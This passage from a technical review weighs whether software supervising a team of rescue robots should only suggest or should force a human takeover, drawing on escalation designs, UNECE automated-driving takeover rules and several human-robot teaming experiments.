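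The case for force is therefore limited to dangers that a program can recognise reliably even in an unfamiliar place. Robot 5's sensors can detect that its tracks are slipping and measure its distance from the ramp, much as an aircraft's instruments can measure its speed against V1. They can't determine whether the shape in robot 2's picture is a hand, so even a program that reliably detects the danger at the ramp could be wrong to pull the supervisor away from robot 2.

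## The case for moving from advice to compulsion by degrees

If the system advised first and forced a switch only as time ran out, the supervisor could still refuse because of the shape in robot 2's picture. Supporters would make the system's authority depend on how urgent the danger is, how much confidence the system assigns to its estimate, and whether the supervisor has responded.

In the earlier example, the supervisor accepted 60% of suggestions. Robot 5's chance of success was 0.64 when the system only suggested a takeover and 0.6 when it forced every switch. If the system suggests first and forces the switch only when she hasn't accepted, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72.

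But waiting takes time. If a late forced switch leaves her with a 0.3 chance, the total falls to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is lower than with the suggestion alone. Forcing the switch helps only if her chance afterwards is still higher than the robot's chance alone. The calculation also ignores robot 2, so she needs a way to refuse.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) proposes a graded policy of this kind for soldiers who supervise robots. At least at first, the system would either ask permission to switch on automation or announce that it will do so unless the soldier objects. It would act without permission only to protect the crew or prevent an accident. This policy covers forced automation, though, and the last step on robot 5's ladder, a forced handover to the human, is riskier.

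### One escalation, step by step

In this example, which uses invented timings, robot 5 will reach the ramp in 40 seconds and the takeover takes 20 seconds. An escalation could run as follows.

| Time left | Step | Trigger | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | Status display: robot 5's bar shrinks | Its trust estimate falls | She is looking at robot 2 |
| 38 s | Suggestion: a message names robot 5 and gives the reason | The expected gain from a takeover is positive | She misses it, or the program is wrong about robot 2 |
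| 32 s | Repeated alert: a tone sounds and the icon flashes | Six seconds pass without an answer | She has learned to ignore the tone |
| 28 s | Announced switch: an eight-second countdown with a "cancel" button | She still hasn't answered, and the sensors can measure the danger reliably | She cancels by reflex, or never sees the countdown |
| 20 s | Forced switch: her screen and joystick change to robot 5 | The countdown ends | She starts steering before she understands the situation |
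| 15 s | Safe stop: the robot holds its position | Five seconds pass without any steering | The robot can't stop on the slope, or blocks the way for others |

A refusal should stop the escalation. If she presses "not now" after the suggestion, the program should not start a countdown as if she hadn't answered. It should ask again only if something has changed, for instance if robot 5 is sliding faster than predicted. Otherwise she would have to refuse the same request three times while trying to study a picture.

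How far the program escalates should depend on how certain its trust estimate is. In unfamiliar surroundings, the estimate may be so uncertain that a takeover could easily do harm, and the program should then stop at the repeated alert. If the escalation starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.41, an estimate that hovers around those values will make messages keep appearing and vanishing. Designers can avoid this by starting the escalation below 0.4 and cancelling it only above, say, 0.6.

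The veto period must give the supervisor time to decide. Eight seconds should cover the 3.5 seconds drivers took to decide without a time limit, plus the time she needs to look up from robot 2. But if she has missed two messages, she may miss the countdown too. Countdowns for robots 4 and 5 could also overlap. She can't drive both at once, so the program would have to send her to the one with the larger gain and stop the other.

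An abrupt change of camera during the forced switch could disorient the supervisor. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an aid for this problem. When people switched between two simulated aircraft, the view pulled back from the first camera to a high view over the second aircraft, then zoomed in. The fully automatic version took 7.5 seconds. Although the aid delayed the new picture, the results suggested that it helped people decide where to point the camera and worked best when they controlled the high view themselves. In the van, a small window could play this transition during the countdown while robot 2's picture stays on the main screen.

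The schedule has no spare time, so if surprise adds five seconds to a takeover, the countdown has to end with 25 seconds left. Then the suggestion has to come earlier, or the supervisor gets less time to answer.

The safe stop also weakens the case for forcing a switch first, since a robot that can stop with 15 seconds left could have stopped with 40 seconds left. Forcing a switch before stopping makes sense only if stopping would do real harm, such as trapping the robots behind, and if the supervisor could probably prevent that harm by driving.

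### What should trigger a step

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five ways to trigger a change in automation: critical events, the person's performance, physiological measurements, a model that predicts when the person will struggle, and combinations of these. Each has a weakness for robot 5. Event triggers cover only the dangers designers anticipated. Performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, but robot 5 has 40 seconds. Physiological measurements are faster, but by 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they worked in rough field conditions.

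Faster sensors wouldn't settle what the system should do. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) argues that detecting a change in a person's condition doesn't establish what the change means, what it will lead to, or whether automation should intervene. For example, a fast heartbeat could mean that the supervisor is overwhelmed, or that she has just recognised a hand. Vogl proposes a series of stages, from checking the signal to forecasting the risk, in which each inference must meet a standard of evidence before the next one can use it. A separate policy then limits what the system may do. The escalation for robot 5 avoids interpreting such signals by relying on whether the supervisor answers, though her silence is ambiguous too.

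An experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe supports triggers based on performance. People supervised a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle while watching for changes on a map. In one condition, software began identifying targets for them only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes. In another, it started at a fixed point for everyone. People noticed more changes with either version than with no automation, and they noticed the most with the performance-based version.

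However, a change of any kind might renew people's attention, so the benefit may not come from the trigger itself. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by changing the level of automation according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, but the performance-based system changed levels significantly more often, so supervisors would have had more changes to keep track of without any measurable benefit.

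The way a system makes the change also seems to matter. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments on adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust developed better when the trigger was an event or the person's state, the system made the change visible, and the person could quickly override it. Performance-based changes that were opaque or badly timed could damage trust or make people fixate on one thing. The announced switch with a veto period fits these findings better than a sudden forced switch.

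### Letting the supervisor set the level

Some researchers would rather not let the computer raise its own level of automation. They prefer adaptable automation, in which the supervisor decides when the division of work changes, to adaptive automation in the narrow sense, in which the system decides. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, calls the adaptable kind the forefront of human-automation teaming.

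The main argument for letting only the supervisor change the setting is predictability. A supervisor who has set robot 5 to manual control knows whether she or the software is driving it. If the system can also change the setting, she has to keep checking it, and a mistake about the current setting can lead to a mode error. For example, she might leave robot 5 alone because she thinks its software is steering when the software is waiting for her input.

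Experiments described by Ruff and Calhoun suggest that such errors are a risk when levels vary. People who assigned tasks to several simulated aircraft and then rerouted them performed better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. Ruff and Calhoun warn that fine adjustments during a mission could cancel out the benefit of automation. The warning applies to adaptable systems too, because a supervisor who has set six robots to four different levels also has to remember which robot is at which level.

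The adaptable system in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) let pilots switch between four modes during a mission, from manual flight to "plays", high-level instructions that the automation carries out. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, participants wanted even more flexibility, including the ability to combine modes within one task.

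The usual reply is that managing automation is work. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* that choosing the level of automation adds a task for pilots who may already have too much to do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off in which letting the person change the level, rather than the system, makes the system's behaviour easier to predict but increases the person's workload. In the van, the supervisor would have to notice robot 5 before she could change its setting, so adaptable automation would fail in the case that the escalation is meant to handle.

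People may want that control even when they are busy. In *Adaptive Task Allocation Preferences in Different Workload Scenarios in Driving Automation Systems*, Taylor, Garcia and colleagues (2022) showed driving videos to 156 people and asked whether they would rather decide how to divide the tasks between themselves and the car or let the car decide. They preferred to decide themselves 74% of the time in busy scenes and 67% in quiet ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. However, the participants didn't rate the busy videos as more demanding overall. Nobody was actually driving either, so the survey measured imagined preferences, which may be quite different from what people can manage.

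Setting the rules before the mission could reduce the work without giving the decision to the computer. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that lets people specify in advance when automation should start, as one US Army helicopter system did. Before any robot enters the car park, the supervisor could decide that a robot near a drop should stop without asking, and that no countdown may interrupt her while she has a picture marked as a possible casualty. The second rule would protect her work on robot 2, but only if she remembered to mark the picture. Rules set in advance also can't cover everything that happens in a collapsed building.

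People who have agreed to an automatic change of control may still not be ready when it happens. In the trials behind *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, people lined up a robot with a valve while the software highlighted the valve on their screen. As soon as the software determined that they had finished, it took control to close the valve. The researchers found that such changes could be a problem for operators even when planned. A short countdown would help a supervisor prepare for the change, even under rules she wrote herself.

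### How a car asks its driver to take over

Automated cars already use a detailed escalation procedure. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that drive a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system does the driving while it is on. When it needs the driver, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The rules below come from the version that took effect in January 2023.

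The escalation begins before anything goes wrong, because the car has to check that somebody could respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. An empty seat triggers a takeover request after one second.

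A request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car also switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens. Within four seconds, the warning has to become stronger and include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The system keeps driving throughout. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

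If the driver fell asleep, a car that used all of these periods would begin to stop about 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) after the driver last seemed available. The delay could be longer, because the ten seconds is a minimum. It is acceptable only if the car can drive safely without help throughout.

Under UNECE's rules, the car forces the driver's attention by stopping the film they are watching, but it doesn't normally force a handover. The software gives up control only when the driver acts, for instance by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road. If the driver doesn't act, the car goes straight from the warning to a safe stop, without the forced switch in robot 5's escalation.

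The time available affects who acts. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the strongest braking that a minimum risk manoeuvre should normally use. It must therefore make the request at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down earlier.

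Sudden dangers leave no time for gradual escalation. UNECE requires sensors with a forward range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. A car at that speed would reach an obstacle at that distance in about four seconds, when the takeover request might only be starting to get stronger. The system therefore has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, and it may suppress driver input that would cause one. The driver makes the decisions that can wait, much as Inagaki's model leaves the pilot in charge when an aircraft is far below V1.

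A fixed period also has to suit slow drivers. Suppose most people take over within four seconds but one in twenty needs 12. A car that waited ten seconds would start a minimum risk manoeuvre after 5% of requests, even though the average takeover time would be well under ten seconds. In the van, the 20 seconds allowed for saving robot 5 should likewise reflect the supervisor's slow takeovers as well as her average.

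A driver who takes the wheel quickly may still drive badly, and several of UNECE's rules cover the moments just after the driver takes hold of it. When a driver responds to a request by grasping the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from eye or head movements, before it switches off. The car may then keep correcting the steering for a while and gradually reduce its help, but emergency braking stays on. The car must not automatically switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which could leave the driver unsure what the car was still doing.

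The joystick in the van could follow similar rules. A nudge wouldn't count as a takeover until the supervisor had looked at robot 5's camera, and the robot's software would keep correcting for slipping tracks during her first few seconds of steering.

### When nobody takes over

During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and tries to reach the safest place it can. If it can change lanes safely, that might be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, which could leave a stationary car in fast traffic. The driver can still take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, it can't move again without manual input, and the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

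A severe fault can make the car begin this manoeuvre at once, without the ten-second wait. But any escalation that ends with a safe stop may fail, because the fault that makes the stop necessary may also damage the brakes or sensors. If robot 5's tracks have lost their grip, it may be unable to hold its position, however early the program decides to stop it. The program would therefore have to stop the robot while its tracks still grip, and the supervisor could decide later whether to drive it out.

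Newer rules extend the approach to cars without drivers. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS* (AUTOCRYPT), which describes the parallel global technical regulation, distinguishes features that need a "fallback user" to take over on request from features that don't. If a feature has a fallback user, the system must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person isn't there or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

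*ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE to clarify guidance on the rules, states that automated driving features must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place whether or not a person is present. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems. A car that can stop safely without its driver depends less on whether the driver can meet those demands.

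Designers also need to know how often an escalation ends in a stop. UNECE's 2023 rules require each car to record its takeover requests, the reasons for them and any minimum risk manoeuvres. The 2026 rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their systems perform on the road (UN News, 2026). A similar log in the van could record the last step each escalation reached. If many suggestions went unanswered until the countdown, designers could check whether the messages were unclear, came too early or named the wrong robot.

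A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to answer a request, so any human help has to come from a distance. With remote driving, a person steers the car over a data link. With remote assistance, the person answers a question or proposes a route, and the car's software still drives. Only remote driving is a handover of control. It is also more sensitive to delay, because a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres during a half-second lag, while a late answer to a question only keeps a stationary car waiting.

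Robot 5's escalation could add a step from remote assistance. Before asking the supervisor to drive, the robot could stop and send her one picture with the question "Is the left side clear?" If she can answer in three seconds, she saves most of the 20 seconds a takeover would need. She can also finish looking at robot 2's picture before answering.

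## Does forcing the choice of robot improve joint performance?

In experiments, computers that chose the robot for the supervisor sometimes did clearly better than people choosing for themselves, and sometimes made no measurable difference. The results seem to have depended more on how well the computer chose than on how much authority it had.

### A policy that should have won

Forcing the choice of robot can help most when people choose badly, and Crandall and colleagues found that they often do. In their first study, 16 people each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to collect 22 tokens from an unmapped building. For each token, the person sent a robot to the right place, "picked up" the token by finding a city on a map of the United States, and got the robot out through one of two exits. The team lost a point for every robot still inside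 at the end.

People collected the most tokens with teams of about six robots, but they kept losing more robots as team size increased. With eight robots, the average person sent more than six into the building in the first minute. Too many robots were still inside near the end, so people spent much of the last minute turning them round, often before the robots had collected anything. Only three people avoided the problem by using fewer robots.

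To find a better policy, the researchers simulated the mission using data from these sessions. They modeled how a robot's situation changes with and without someone attending to it, how long people take to pick the next robot, and which one they pick. By changing only which robot is picked, they could predict how the score would change if people chose differently.

Each policy ranked four robot states, such as waiting for a goal or needing a new route, and could use a different ranking in each of the eight minutes. Four states can be ranked in 24 ways, so there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, policies. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful policies and mixes and alters the others. The best policy it found gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. With eight robots, the simulation predicted that this policy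 would raise the score by nearly three points and cut the number of lost robots by more than half.

In the second study, 12 people who had never used the system supervised eight robots in each of the three modes: Manual (free choice), Guided (highlighted recommendations) and Auto (the "Next" button). The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest in Auto mode, although the three modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.609).

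Slower work explains part of this. Interactions with a robot took about 1.6 seconds longer in Auto mode than in Manual mode, and about 1.0 second longer than in Guided mode. People who hadn't chosen the robot sometimes needed extra time to understand its situation. If a visit normally takes 12 seconds, an eight-minute mission has room for 40 visits, but an extra 1.6 seconds per visit reduces this to 35. The researchers' simulation had been inaccurate mainly because they assumed that people work equally fast whoever chooses the robot. When they put in the longer times, its predictions for Auto mode agreed well with the real results.

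A much smaller change had already made the predictions inaccurate. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average city search from 20 to 15 seconds. The researchers had to correct for this before they could judge the policy fairly. A program that chose robots for the supervisor in the van would rely on similar measurements, which a new joystick or a slower radio link could make wrong.

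The suggestions had little influence on which robot people chose. In Manual mode, people's choices matched the policy about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. This rose to about 60% in Guided mode and over 95% in Auto mode, where people could still reject a robot. If people in Guided mode followed a share *a* of the suggestions and otherwise chose as they did in Manual mode, then *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.5 = 0.6, so *a* is 0.2.

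Auto mode therefore changed many more choices than Guided mode, without improving the score. Either the recommended robots were barely better, or the slower interactions cancelled out the benefit. One participant had decided that ignoring the recommendations carried no severe penalty, which fits the first explanation.

Auto mode lowered participants' reported workload, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and eight liked Guided mode best. Several said the highlighting in Guided mode drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed.

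With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a useful difference. The reported statistics also suggest that the test treated the 36 scores as coming from 36 people, though each person had used all three modes. Comparing each person's scores across modes would have removed differences in skill between people and made the test more sensitive. If scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, a comparison of two separate groups of 12 would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the gain the researchers were looking for.

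### Pulling people away after 30 seconds

In Auto mode, the computer chose the next robot, and people pressed "Next" when they were ready to switch to it. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) tested a system that also interrupted people.

In the experiment, 48 people worked in pairs to find victims with 24 simulated robots per pair. Half of the pairs divided the robots, 12 to each person, and the other half shared all 24. The robots explored by themselves. When a victim appeared on a robot's camera, a participant selected that robot, steered it if necessary and marked the victim on a map.

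Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. In one, they had no help with their timing. In another, anyone who had spent 30 seconds on one robot got a message and a beep to move on, which they could ignore. In the third, they got the same cue, and five seconds later the system switched anyone still on that robot to another one. The robot they left went back to exploring alone.

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how many victims people found, missed or marked in the wrong place. When each person had separate robots, though, the conditions differed in how quickly people marked victims (p = 0.024). The average time between a victim appearing on a camera and someone marking it was 88.0 seconds with suggestions, 103.2 with no cue and 128.6 with forced switches. Gao and colleagues suggest that the forced switches interrupted people's work and that people then needed time to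 reorient themselves.

These times varied widely, with standard deviations of 59 to 71 seconds. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 41-second gap between suggestions and forced switches is about twice its standard error (how much such a gap would typically vary by chance), while the 15-second gap between suggestions and no cue is less than one standard error. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people marked faster with suggestions than with forced switches, but weak evidence that they marked faster than with no cue.

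The forced version was also seriously handicapped because it sent people to a random robot, whereas people who followed a suggestion could look at the cameras and choose. The system picked from the other 11 of the 12 robots, so if two of those had a victim in view, a random switch would reach one of them only 18% of the time. The program's accuracy in the break-even condition for forcing would be close to chance, so forcing should do worse even if interruptions did no harm.

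The other handicap was the timing of the forced switch. In an earlier rescue experiment the researchers cite, people took about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot. The forced switch came after exactly 35 seconds, so it probably pulled many people away when they had nearly finished. When the researchers later simulated their experiment, they assumed that 60% of the visits the system cut short produced no mark.

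The cues shortened the average time between selecting a robot and marking a victim, but this does not necessarily mean they improved performance. A forced switch cuts off the longest visits, which lowers the average even if nobody works faster.

For pairs who shared all 24 robots, the cues made no significant difference to how quickly they marked victims. When one person was busy, the other could deal with a new victim. *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012), an earlier report on the experiment, contains a hint that forced switches helped these pairs. It repeats the analysis without each pair's first session, because people improved with practice. In that analysis, pairs with separate robots found the most victims with no cue (22.8 on average), while pairs who shared robots found the most with forced switches (22.6).

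That pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), and it came from only about eight pairs per combination of conditions. If it is real, forced interruptions may do less harm when a partner can finish what the interrupted person was doing. The supervisor in the van has no partner to finish checking robot 2's picture.

### When the computer's choice won

Better evidence for forcing the choice comes from a program that learned what its user wanted. In *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), 12 people guided simulated robots through rooms from a video game, avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. Each person steered one robot with the arrow keys while the others drove themselves, using software that copied that person's earlier steering.

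Each person first managed four robots, which is few enough to watch at once, and chose freely which one to steer. The program learned from these choices. It gave each robot a score for how much the person would want to control it, and assumed that people choose as follows:

P(person chooses robot *i*) = e^(score of robot *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the person chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Training adjusts the scoring to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

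People then managed 12 robots. In one condition they chose the robot themselves, and in the other the program regularly switched them to the robot with the highest score. The team did significantly better with automatic switching (p < 0.001). People also found the robots easier to guide (4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9). They felt more successful, but that difference was no longer significant once they had seen their scores.

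This result matters for robot 5 because the program both chose the robot and put the person in control of it. This combination of forced attention and forced handover still led to better performance than free choice.

However, several features of the task made forcing easier. The robots all moved through the same layout, so a new one probably took little getting used to. Steering robots was also the person's only job, so a forced switch never interrupted work like examining the possible hand in robot 2's picture. And the program sent people to robots they would probably have chosen themselves if they had had time to check all 12. By contrast, the policy Crandall and colleagues tested differed from people's own choices about half the time, so it may have sent them to robots they weren't ready to help.

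Copying a person's priorities also limits how much the program can improve on them. If someone managing four robots neglects those near a ramp, the program will learn to neglect them when there are 12 robots. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can at best match the user's way of scoring robots.

The researchers tested suggestions in a pilot but not in the main experiment. In the pilot, the screen kept showing every robot and highlighted the recommended one. People tended to find this confusing and preferred the automatic switch, whereas Crandall and colleagues found the opposite preference. The researchers give no scores for the pilot, so it isn't clear whether suggestions would have worked as well as forcing the choice.

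### The trigger closest to a trust estimate

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, came closer to basing a takeover on a trust estimate. Their robots learned to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. At each step, the software estimated the probability that the robot would complete the task alone, and defined risk as

risk = 1 − estimated probability of success

A robot with a trust estimate of 0.4 would therefore have a risk of 0.6. The software also measured how unfamiliar the situation was by comparing five neural networks trained on different samples of human demonstrations. If the networks produced different actions, the situation was probably new. The robot called for a person when either measure passed its threshold. The software set both thresholds based on how much of the time the person was willing to help. If that was 1%, each threshold marked the 1% of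 situations the robot had met that scored highest on that measure.

Both measures seem useful. In a separate test of robots trained with this method, the full version completed the task unaided in 73 of 100 attempts. Versions trained with only one of the two measures completed it in 49.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots under four arrangements. In three, they played a memory card game until a chime signaled that they should stop and help a robot. They were instructed to do so immediately and could not refuse. In the fourth, they had no card game, watched all three robots, and decided for themselves when to take over.

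| What started a takeover | Average number of takeovers | Average number of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own decision | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| A large predicted difference between the robot's action and the person's | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| The same prediction, with a rule that made takeovers longer | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| High risk or an unfamiliar situation | 7.9 | 9.2 |

All three automatic versions forced the person's choice of robot, yet one completed three times as many tasks as another. The worst trigger did worse than letting people choose, and the trigger based on risk and unfamiliarity did much better. The worst version called people to robots 22 times, often in situations they found very similar. A designer who tested only that version might have concluded that forced takeovers don't work.

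The comparison with free choice is harder to interpret than the comparison between triggers, because the participants' task differed as well as the way a takeover started. People who chose for themselves did not play the card game, so they had more time to watch the robots, but they also had to keep track of all three, which they found tiring.

The simulation also removed some of the danger of a sudden handover. Robots that had called for help waited in a queue, and the simulation paused until the person pressed a key. A person could therefore spend five seconds working out the ring's position without any loss, whereas Robot 5 would keep sliding during that time.

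### Advice, consent and veto on one task

Neither of these successful systems was fairly tested against a suggestion that people could refuse. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared several levels of authority in one experiment, but for a different kind of decision.

People supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers and other possible targets along several routes. Someone had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end the person chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. Each person completed a five-minute mission at each level:

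- With manual labelling, the person chose the label from a menu.
- With advice, a message stated what the drone thought the label should be, but the person still had to select it.
- With consent, the drone selected the label in advance and the person confirmed or changed it.
- With veto, the drone filed the label itself, and the person could change it afterwards.

At the last level, unlike with a veto period, the drone acted before the person could stop it.

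| Level | Targets identified correctly | Workload (NASA-TLX) | People who chose a wrong route, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

People identified significantly more targets correctly with consent and veto than with manual labelling or advice, and they reported a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other, nor did manual labelling and advice. So few people chose a wrong route that the levels can't be reliably ranked by route choice.

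People handled the drones' mistakes differently across the levels, which the average scores do not show. At each level with help, the drones mislabelled two targets per mission. People left more of these errors uncorrected as the drones gained authority, and the most with veto. With veto, they also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour consent, even though its average score was almost the same.

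The drones missed two of the 26 targets and mislabelled two others, so they were right about 22, or 85%. If the score counts all 26, people who labelled everything by hand did no better than the drones would have done alone. With veto, the person's input added about one correctly labelled target.

Consent may have outperformed advice for reasons that have little to do with authority. The drones supplied the same information in both conditions, and people could reject it in both, but with consent the correct label was usually already in the menu. The wording may also have made consent sound more certain, because the consent message described the drone as having "marked" a target as friendly, whereas the advice message used "thinks".

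Saving a few clicks matters when there are more than 20 targets to label in five minutes. It would matter less in the van, where accepting a takeover takes one click but steering robot 5 to safety takes about 15 seconds. Giving a drone more authority reduces the person's work because the drone can finish the labelling itself, whereas letting a program hand over robot 5 adds to the supervisor's work. The drone experiment supports preparing an action for the supervisor's approval, but it isn't evidence for or against a forced handover.

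The researchers also removed six people whose trust ratings or number of pictures they took themselves were far from the average. The study used extra pictures as its measure of distrust. People who strongly distrust a system may react worst when it acts for them, so the results could make the higher levels seem easier to tolerate than they are.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared displaying trust estimates, using them to suggest a takeover and using them to force one. Crandall and colleagues' policy ranked general states, such as needing a new route, and did not estimate each robot's chance of success. Gao and colleagues' forced switch used no information about the robots. Swamy and colleagues' program estimated what the user wanted. ThriftyDAgger did estimate the chance of success, but people neither saw the estimate nor were allowed to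 refuse to take over.

Recent theory is ahead of the experiments. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) calculates when control should pass between a person and a machine. In one case, the person takes over when the advantage of human control exceeds a penalty divided by *p*, the probability that the person will intervene. If the penalty is 0.5, an attentive person with a *p* of 0.8 takes over when the advantage exceeds about 0.63, and a tired person with a *p* of 0.4 when it exceeds 1.25. *Flip-Team* (2026) treats the same decision as a game in which the person and the machine share a goal but the person may override the machine unpredictably. To use such formulas for the van, designers would first have to measure how often supervisors override the system and how large the penalty of a switch is for them.

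Research on estimating human trust hasn't answered this question either. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* leaves it to future work to change a system's behaviour in response to its trust estimates. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, an October 2026 survey, concludes that it is still unclear how to ensure people step in on time across fleets of humanoid robots.

The studies that found no difference don't show that the policies they compared are equally good, even together with the queue experiments by Lewis and colleagues, where the number of victims found didn't differ either. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then test enough people to rule out anything larger.

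A rough formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, when each person tries both policies:

number of people = 7.84 × (standard deviation of each person's difference in score)² / (difference to detect)²

If that standard deviation is 3 points and a one-point difference matters, the experiment needs about 70 people. With 12 people, it could reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more.

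A fair test would also have to use the same trust estimates at the same moments for every group. One group would see the estimates, another would receive a suggestion naming a robot, and the system would put a third in control of that robot. The robots should keep moving while people orient themselves, and the score should include what happens to the robot they leave.

Finally, the missions should include times when the estimate is wrong, and times when the supervisor has information the program lacks, such as what robot 2's picture might show. Otherwise refusing would never be the right decision, and the experiment would be biased towards forcing.

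## What suggested and imposed switches do to workload and awareness

A suggestion leaves the supervisor to decide whether to take control, while an imposed switch spares her that decision but then requires her to work out where the robot is and what it was doing. Which policy is easier on her depends largely on whether making the decision or catching up with the robot takes more effort.

A rough comparison in seconds is possible. In the experiment by Crandall and colleagues, each visit took about a second longer when the computer chose the robot than when it only highlighted one. Suppose, then, that the supervisor needs three seconds to answer a suggestion, five to get her bearings after a switch she has accepted, and six after a switch she hasn't. Each time the program wants her to switch, the average cost in seconds is:

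with a suggestion = 3 + 5 × (share of suggestions she accepts)

with an imposed switch = 6

Suggesting takes 5.5 seconds on average if she accepts half of the suggestions, which is quicker than imposing, and 7.5 seconds if she accepts 90%, which is slower. The two take equal time at 60% acceptance. Suggestions save time mainly when she refuses them, because she then doesn't need to reorient. A supervisor who accepts nearly every suggestion still spends three seconds deciding on each one, though her decision rarely changes the outcome.

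The calculation leaves out how demanding those seconds are and how much she understands afterwards, so it can't replace measurements of workload and situation awareness.

### What it costs to decide

Deciding when to use automation can itself take effort. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave students three tasks at once: holding a moving circle on target with a joystick, balancing fuel between tanks, and watching an automated system for faults. In one experiment, half of the students could press a key to automate the joystick task for ten seconds whenever they liked. For each of the others, the task was automated at the same times as for someone in the first group, without the student being able to choose when.

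The students who had the choice reported a significantly higher workload (73.5 on the NASA-TLX, compared with 60.5) and made significantly larger errors in managing the fuel. Their situation awareness did not differ significantly. Bailey and colleagues think these students had to keep judging their own performance to know when they needed help, which amounted to a fourth task. Most of these students automated the joystick task for only about 7% of the session, so having the option may have been tiring even though they seldom used it. Those who switched more often reported a higher workload and steered worse, but they may have switched more because they were already struggling.

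The students in the experiment had to notice for themselves that they needed help, whereas a supervisor who gets a message about robot 5 only has to say yes or no. The experiment therefore probably overstates the burden of deciding about a suggestion.

The experiment probably also understates how disruptive an imposed switch can be. The joystick task stayed in the same place on the same screen, so students who lost or regained control of it had little to readjust to. Even the timing of the switches seemed to matter little. In a companion experiment, a program switched the task according to each student's brain activity, while a partner got the same switches regardless of the partner's own brain activity. Workload averaged 58.6 with the matched switches and 63.3 with the unmatched ones, but the difference was not significant. If the supervisor's screen suddenly changed from robot 2's camera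 to robot 5's, she would have much more to work out.

In Clamann's simulated air-traffic task, the 40 participants did significantly better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to do harm when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, because considering a suggestion would add to work that was already mentally demanding. The results did not show this, but such an effect could easily have gone undetected, because the participants were divided among four types of automation and a group with none, with only about eight people in each group.

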